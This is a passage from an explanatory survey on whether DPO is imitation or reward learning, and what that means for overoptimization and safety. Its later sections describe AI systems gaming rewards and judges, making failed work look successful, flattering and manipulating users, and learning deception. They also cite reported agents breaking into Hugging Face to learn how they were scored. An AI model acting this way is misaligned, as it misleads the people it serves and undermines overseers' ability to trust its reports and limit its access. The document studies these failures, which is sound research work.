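A more direct test of the imitation label is to train a clone and a DPO policy on the same records and compare their behavior. *Offline RL for Adaptive Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization* (Sharifullin, Gorshkov and Clay, 2026) does this for a retrieval task. Health insurers often require approval before a procedure, and the decision depends on rules scattered over many documents. The agent sees a request, retrieves one passage at a time from a collection of 186, and decides when to stop. It gains a point if the passages support the correct decision, loses one if they don't, and loses 0.1 points for each retrieval.

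The records were 2,000 episodes from simple strategies, such as always retrieving three or five passages. In addition to behavior cloning and DPO, the researchers used two offline reinforcement learning methods. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) learns the value of each action and lowers its estimates for actions that are rare in the records. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) clones the recorded actions but gives more weight to those with a high estimated advantage. The table gives results on 200 new requests.

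| Method | Correct decisions | Average number of steps | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always retrieve five passages | 62.0% | 6.0 | −0.26 |
| Behavior cloning | 92.0% | 20.0 | −1.06 |
| CQL | 92.0% | 20.0 | −1.06 |
| IQL | 62.5% | 3.4 | +0.01 |
| DPO | 92.0% | 10.6 | −0.12 |

In this experiment, the algorithms' usual labels predicted their behavior poorly. DPO made as many correct decisions as the clone in about half the steps, and a method that only imitated the records should not have differed so much from the clone. CQL is a reinforcement learning method by any definition, but it behaved exactly like the clone. IQL earned the highest return with a weighted form of cloning.

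The test has serious limits, though. Sharifullin and colleagues built DPO's pairs by comparing the returns of whole episodes, but they trained the clone on good and bad episodes alike, so only DPO's training data showed which episodes were better. A fairer imitation baseline would clone only the episodes with higher returns, but the study didn't include one. DPO also started from a clone, so its result reflects both methods.

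The clone also failed to imitate the recorded strategies faithfully. The recorded episodes lasted three to eight steps, but the clone always continued to the limit of 20. This is probably because each episode contains many retrievals and only one decision to stop, so stopping was never the clone's most probable action. Its high accuracy came from retrieving far more than the strategies it was supposed to copy did.

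The way the pairs were built is also a problem. DPO on complete episodes did not work well because it could not extend to episodes longer than those in the records, so Sharifullin and colleagues paired individual actions taken at the same step of a better and a worse episode. By that step the two agents have usually retrieved different passages, so the actions respond to different situations. But the unknown constant in DPO's derivation cancels only when both answers respond to the same prompt. The argument that the log-ratio is a reward therefore does not apply to this version, even though it uses DPO's loss.

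Finally, the policy was a small network that chose among 11 actions, the requests were synthetic, and fixed rules determined the correct decisions. The study shows that the DPO loss can produce different behavior than cloning does, but we can't infer from it how large the difference is for language models.

### Comparisons in 2026

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared methods in one code base on instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a grade-school math benchmark. SGRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt.

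| Training | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% |
| SGRPO | 32.5% | 58.0% | Not run | Not run |

At 1.5 billion parameters, imitation beat DPO by five points, and reinforcement learning beat both. At 7 billion, DPO beat imitation by seven points, and SimPO went from last place to first. Li concludes that rankings from small models don't carry over to larger ones.

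Part of this reversal comes from how the benchmark scores answers. The main scores require a particular format, which explains the strange drop at 3 billion parameters, where the untrained model scores 62.9% under more flexible scoring. At 7 billion, flexible scoring would nearly close the gap between supervised fine-tuning and SimPO, raising the first by 3.9 points to about 80.3% and lowering the second by 4.9 points to about 80.9%. On a harder math benchmark, the five methods tested at 1.5 billion parameters scored within 0.54 points of each other.

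The comparison between imitation and DPO changes both the training answers and the loss. Supervised fine-tuning used the dataset's reference solutions, while DPO used pairs the model had generated. SGRPO had no KL penalty, so it did not share DPO's objective. The comparison among DPO-style methods is better controlled. Li tested 20 of them, training a 1.5-billion-parameter model five times with each, and none was significantly better than standard DPO.

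Lambert likewise says in *Lecture 6*, part of a 2026 course on RLHF, that the base model and the data matter far more than the choice among these variants. He thinks DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one, and he expects laboratories with enough engineers to prefer methods that can reach higher performance. Some developers combine DPO with reinforcement learning. Liquid AI, for example, trained its LFM2 models with a length-normalized DPO on partly online data, then used reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

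### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

An experiment that measures the effect of one design choice has to hold the other columns of the grid fixed, along with the starting model, the reference policy and the scoring. It must also give every method the same information about quality and a similar amount of tuning. For example, a model could write 25 answers to each prompt, and a single reward model could rank them. Training one copy of the model to clone the best answer and another with DPO on the best and worst answers would then isolate the combined effect of the pairwise loss and the rejected answers. Replacing the model's answers with those from an older dataset, ranked by the same reward model, would isolate the effect of on-policy data.

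Experiments that compare these algorithms can't hold every choice fixed at once. Tang and colleagues matched the distance from the starting model without accounting for computation, whereas Swamy and colleagues matched the number of gradient steps. Neither measure includes the computation needed to generate and score the extra answers used in online training. With a fixed amount of computation, offline DPO could use more data or a larger model, and might perform better. Experiments also can't test PPO with every combination of choices, because it needs samples from the current policy.

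Classifying DPO as imitation changes how people interpret experiments that compare it with PPO. Someone who accepts that classification will take PPO's better results in the experiments by Xu and colleagues as evidence that learning from rewards is better than copying. But online DPO uses the same loss as DPO and still shows much of PPO's advantage. If that loss is imitation, then imitation works better on fresh answers than on old ones, and the important factor is where the answers come from, not whether there is a reward.

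If DPO imitates the chosen answers, developers should spend their money on better ones. If it learns a reward, they should make sure the comparisons cover the answers the model is likely to give and are labeled accurately. In experiments by Tang and colleagues, answers close to the model's own were more useful than answers of higher quality, which fits the second recommendation better.

The classification also affects which baseline seems necessary. Researchers who classify DPO as reward learning tend to compare it with PPO and may leave out supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers. Without that baseline, they can't tell whether any improvement required the rejected answers or whether training on the chosen answers alone would have been enough.

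## Whether the classification tells us anything about safety

People sometimes infer that if DPO is imitation, it should be safer than two-stage RLHF. Besides the classification itself, this inference needs three premises. The first is that imitation is comparatively safe, because a model that copies human behavior should have ordinary human faults. The second is that training on a reward teaches a model to exploit errors in the reward by finding behavior that scores well without being good. The third is that such training makes a model seek reward for its own sake.

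### How safe imitation is

A 2026 forum post, *Four LLM loss functions four flavors of LLM misalignment*, links each kind of training to a typical failure.

| Training | What it trains for | Typical failure | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning | Imitating text | Human vices | Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in 2023 urged a journalist to leave his wife |
| RLHF and DPO | Human approval | Flattery | GPT-4o, an OpenAI model notorious for praising its users |
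| Reinforcement learning with automatic checks | Passing the check | Ruthlessly literal optimization | The 2026 break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
| Reinforcement learning with a language model as judge | The judge's approval | Tricking the judge | Models that make failed work look successful |

In the comments, the post's author agrees that imitation looks the least worrying of the four, since developers can in principle fix a problem by changing the data. But models trained only by imitation are less capable.

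Imitation is only as safe as what the model imitates. The author notes that fine-tuning a model on the transcripts of a ruthless optimizer can produce another ruthless optimizer, even with the ordinary imitation loss. The author also cites experiments in which fine-tuning on insecure code made a model misbehave in unrelated conversations. One reader of the post's LessWrong version says the rows differ in where errors come from, since imitation goes wrong when the model generalizes badly from its examples, while the other methods go wrong mostly because the grader makes mistakes.

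The post puts DPO in the row for human approval, but DPO's labels can come from any of the four sources. Pang and colleagues used an automatic check to pair correct solutions with incorrect ones. GPT-4 judged the answers in UltraFeedback. SPIN uses demonstrations as the preferred answers and the model's own answers as the rejected ones, so it imitates. We can therefore learn more about the likely failure from the source of the labels than from the name of the loss.

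Even with purely imitative labels, DPO offers less reassurance than behavior cloning, because a small beta makes it amplify the differences between the expert and the reference policy. If the expert flatters users more often than the reference policy does, the trained model can flatter them far more than the expert does.

### Deceptive answers and the pursuit of power

An argument from AI safety forums in 2024 treats DPO as a way of conditioning a generative model on people's rankings, much like the Bayesian view of RLHF. It concludes that DPO and PPO-based RLHF reward deceptive answers but do not reward the pursuit of power. If $h$ is a human rater, the trained policy is roughly

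$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(h,x)}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\omega\sim h(y)}\big[U_h(\omega)\big],$$

where $h(y)$ is the distribution of outcomes $\omega$ that the rater expects from the answer $y$, and $U_h$ is how much the rater values each outcome. What actually happens after someone follows the answer appears nowhere in the formula.

Suppose one piece of business advice would earn $100, and the rater correctly expects this. Another would earn nothing, but convinces the rater that it would earn $500. The formula favors the worthless advice, even if the rater discovers the deception after choosing.

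According to the argument, plans for gaining power are different because raters read a plan instead of carrying it out and observing the result. A rater who recognizes a grab for power will reject it, and one who doesn't will give the plan no extra credit for succeeding later. A model is also very unlikely to hit on a long, complex strategy by chance, and training could build one up gradually only if raters rewarded the intermediate steps.

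The formula describes DPO only loosely, because it omits the reference policy and averages over the policy's own answers, which ordinary DPO does not sample. The main point still applies, since DPO's labels record which answer looked better to a rater, not which had better consequences.

A commenter objected that the labels often come from a reward model, whose errors could favor answers no human would choose. The reply was that a reward model adds another judgment between the policy and real consequences, which strengthens the case that training does not reward real power. That seems right, but a reward model's errors can still reinforce other unwanted behavior.

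A more serious objection is that training may fail to remove tendencies that it does not reward. Pretraining text contains a lot of deception, so a model may have learned to deceive before any preference training. Suppose 9% of a model's behavior comes from honest helpfulness, 1% comes from a hidden aim that looks identical to raters, and 90% is visibly bad. If training eliminates only the visibly bad behavior, honest helpfulness rises to 90% and the hidden aim to 10%, which makes the hidden aim ten times as common even though the ratio between the two is unchanged. This example treats a model as a mixture of separate characters, which may be too simple. But the argument's defender conceded that RLHF does not reliably remove power-seeking that arises in other ways, and claimed only that RLHF does not favor it.

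Other objections concerned more capable systems. If a model could plan in private for hours before answering, its first dangerous answer might succeed before a rater could judge it. Developers might also start training on measured outcomes once people could no longer evaluate the answers. The defender agreed that extrapolating from current methods to such systems would be unwise. Training on outcomes is now common. Olmo 3, for instance, goes through reinforcement learning with automatic checks after DPO, so the argument covers only part of its training.

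A model could still be unsafe even if it had no direct incentive to seek power. tailcalled (2024) argues in *RLHF is the worst possible thing done when facing the alignment problem* that conflict with adversaries pushes systems toward maximizing some utility function without limit, and that nobody knows a utility function that would be acceptable to maximize this way. That objection would apply to DPO whether it learns a reward or imitates preferred answers.

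### Learning online and offline

Participants in another forum debate disagreed about whether reinforcement learning is the source of the danger. Some blamed online learning for the best-known cases of reward hacking, such as a boat in the racing game CoastRunners that scored points without finishing the race. An online learner tries new behavior and repeats whatever scores well. Experiments had found that offline reinforcement learning is surprisingly tolerant of a wrong reward, because it keeps the learner close to the recorded behavior. On this view, DPO's fixed dataset matters more for safety than whether DPO counts as reinforcement learning.

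Recent experiments support the worry that training on a reward teaches a model to exploit it, at least in online learning, where the model's own attempts earn the reward. *Emergent Deceptive Behaviors in Reward-Optimizing LLMs* trained language models with reinforcement learning in five games, each with a different loophole, and the models consistently learned to exploit the loopholes. *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge in LLMs Trained on User\* Feedback* found that optimizing for the approval of users, rather than hired annotators, reliably led to manipulation and deception.

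Opponents of the online–offline view replied that offline learning is safe but gives a learner little chance of developing new abilities, because it never tries anything new. They concluded that developers who want more capable systems will not rely on it. Supporters of the view cited a simulated robot that learned to hop continuously from recordings in which it often fell over. Opponents considered this a very small step beyond the data.

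The two sides also disagreed about how much can be learned about future methods from present ones. Some noted that the basic algorithm for training language models with rewards dates from 1992, and thought it a bad habit to dismiss current evidence because of unknown future algorithms. Others thought systems that learn to evaluate situations and plan ahead were a better guide to the future. Some also expected people to turn language models into agents however developers train them. The Hugging Face break-in suggests that this last concern was justified.

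Because DPO trains offline, nobody judges the model's new answers, so it cannot find a new exploit and immediately receive credit for it. But DPO does not automatically share the tolerance of offline reinforcement learning. The offline methods in the debate avoid behavior missing from their training data, whereas the DPO loss does not penalize answers outside the dataset. In the refusal experiment, DPO shifted probability to harmful answers without any online exploration.

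### Overoptimization without a reward model

In an online discussion of DPO, one researcher suspected that the method makes reward hacking implicit instead of eliminating it, because DPO starts from the RLHF objective and so should give the policy similar incentives. The researcher proposed using DPO to repeat an experiment that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had run with explicit reward models. In their experiment, as training moved a policy further from its starting point, the reward model's score kept rising while a more trusted measure of quality rose and then fell. Researchers call this overoptimization.

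Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues ran this kind of test in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). They fine-tuned Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, then trained them on 92,000 preference pairs with DPO, IPO or SLiC, a DPO-style method with a different loss. They used seven values of beta for each loss and model size, so some policies could move much further from the reference policy than others. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries of 256 new posts with the summaries in the dataset.

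With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the reference policy grew. Policies with a weak constraint usually did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. After that, they kept moving away from the reference policy and their summaries got worse. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Models are now far larger, so these results may overstate the problem today.

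The team fitted the same curve that Gao and colleagues had used,

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})},$$

where $R$ is quality and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. It peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. The typical error was half that of a parabola in the KL divergence itself, but a parabola in $d$ fit about as well. The experiments are therefore good evidence of a rise and fall, and weaker evidence for this particular formula.

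Neither the accuracy of the implicit reward nor the training loss, the usual measures of training progress, predicted the decline. The accuracy had almost no correlation with the win rate for DPO and SLiC. It correlated weakly for IPO, but only because larger models did better on both. A developer who monitored only accuracy and loss could miss the point at which more training started to do harm.

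Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues attributed the decline to the fact that many policies fit the same comparisons equally well, and some of them favor answers outside the data. They illustrated this with a small network that makes three choices in a row, each from three options. They trained it on three demonstrations, then on a single comparison between two of the 27 possible sequences. All three losses moved substantial probability to sequences outside the comparison, although the results varied a lot between runs.

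The equations also suggest why a small beta might make the decline worse. In the token-level account of DPO, the value of an unfinished answer is a smoothed maximum over the possible next tokens, and it approaches the true maximum as beta shrinks. If the reference policy gives two continuations 50% each and they are worth 1 and 0, the smoothed value is 0.62 when beta is 1 and 0.93 when beta is 0.1. A small beta therefore gives more influence to the continuation with the highest estimate, even if that estimate is wrong about text outside the data. However, these equations can describe any language model, so they can help interpret the decline but don't show what caused it.

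The experiment largely confirms that removing the reward model does not remove overoptimization. It does not show that DPO learns a reward, because supervised learning can also pick up misleading features, and the experiment had no behavior-cloning baseline to show whether imitation would have declined at the same distance. One misleading feature was length, which explained more of the implicit reward in the smallest model than in the larger ones. In the RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, Lambert lists other typical signs of overoptimized chat models, such as stock phrases, hedging, excessive apologies and sycophancy.

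### How small biases grow

Shapira, Benade and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how optimizing a learned reward can turn a slight bias in preference data into a strong tendency. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's belief even when it is wrong. Their analysis shows that the direction of the change depends on the covariance, under the starting model, between agreeing with the user and receiving a high reward. If a share $p$ of the starting model's answers agree, this covariance is

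$$p\,(1-p)\,\big(\bar r_{\text{agree}}-\bar r_{\text{disagree}}\big),$$

where each $\bar r$ is an average reward. For weak optimization, sycophancy therefore increases whenever agreeing answers have the higher average reward. In their experiments such gaps were common.

We can use this to compare imitation with DPO. Suppose the reference policy agrees with a user's false claim 30% of the time and corrects it otherwise. Labelers follow the Bradley–Terry model and give agreement a reward only 0.2 higher than correction, so 55% of them prefer the answer that agrees. If both answers in each pair come from the reference policy, the optimal policies are as follows.

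| Method | Answers that agree with the false claim |
|---|---|
| Reference policy | 30% |
| Cloning the chosen answers | 32% |
| DPO or two-stage RLHF, beta 1 | 34% |
| DPO or two-stage RLHF, beta 0.1 | 76% |

In this case, imitation is safer because it reproduces the labelers' bias without amplifying it much. But DPO resembles RLHF in this comparison. Anyone who calls DPO imitation and expects it to amplify the bias as little as cloning does would badly underestimate the sycophancy at a small beta.

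Developers often correct a bias they have noticed, for example by penalizing long answers. Lamparth and colleagues show that this can shift the problem to another feature, an effect they call reward bias substitution. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning against an explicit reward model and added a length penalty. At the strongest penalty, the average answer shortened from 204 to 170 tokens, but accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%. Training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence where they had started, so the penalty caused these changes.

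Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on a fixed collection of answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that creates a new bias, even if the testers know the true reward. A reliable test has to include answers from the policies that training produces and measure features other than the corrected one. The theory also covers DPO's implicit reward, although the training experiment used an explicit one. None of 30 published methods for reducing bias in preference training was reported with enough evidence to establish success by this standard.

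The earlier experiments on overoptimization fit this pattern. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tried a version of DPO that corrects for length, and quality still fell at high KL divergence, perhaps more than without the correction. They did not measure whether another bias had replaced length, so the result is only suggestive.

### Selected by a reward, encoding a reward, pursuing a reward

The remaining premise is that training a model with a reward makes it seek reward. The phrase "DPO learns a reward" can suggest this, but it conflates three different claims about a policy.

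In two-stage RLHF, an explicit reward model selects the policy, whereas in DPO the labelers' choices select it. If the premises of DPO's derivation hold, the result is the same policy that the labelers' reward would have selected directly. DPO's implicit reward cannot have selected the policy, because we compute it from the policy. During training, it affects only how much each preference pair counts. Rewards play a similar role in the simplest reinforcement learning algorithms, where they scale each update and the model need not represent them.

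The implicit reward supports the claim that the policy encodes a reward. A FAR.AI talk, *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, describes the two terms in the DPO loss as implicit rewards that the model learns. Strictly speaking, the trained model and its reference policy encode the reward together, since scoring an answer requires both. Encoding a reward in this sense is not a sign of danger, because a behavior-cloned model also has an implicit reward.

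The implicit reward is not evidence that the policy pursues a reward, meaning that it chooses actions because it expects them to increase that reward. We would expect a system that pursues a reward to change its behavior on learning that the scoring rule had changed, and perhaps to interfere with the scoring. Every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, because that reward is defined by the policy's own probabilities. This is true even of a program that prints random letters, which pursues nothing.

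The Hamiltonian-cycle experiment shows that a model can encode a reward without pursuing it. The DPO model's probabilities provided a reliable score for routes, but the model did not act to obtain high scores.

Agents trained in other ways provide better evidence for the pursuit of reward. METR, an independent evaluator, examined the Hugging Face break-in and found that the agents seemed mainly motivated to learn how the evaluation calculated their scores (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026). That resembles the behavior people fear from reward-trained systems, though motives inferred from agents' actions and written reasoning are uncertain.

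A DPO model could acquire the same habit if its chosen answers came from agents like these, and so could a model fine-tuned on their transcripts. To find out whether a model has the habit, researchers would have to change how a task is scored, tell the model about the change, and see whether its behavior follows the new score. They would need to run the same test on a behavior-cloned model, because a model trained either way could have the habit.
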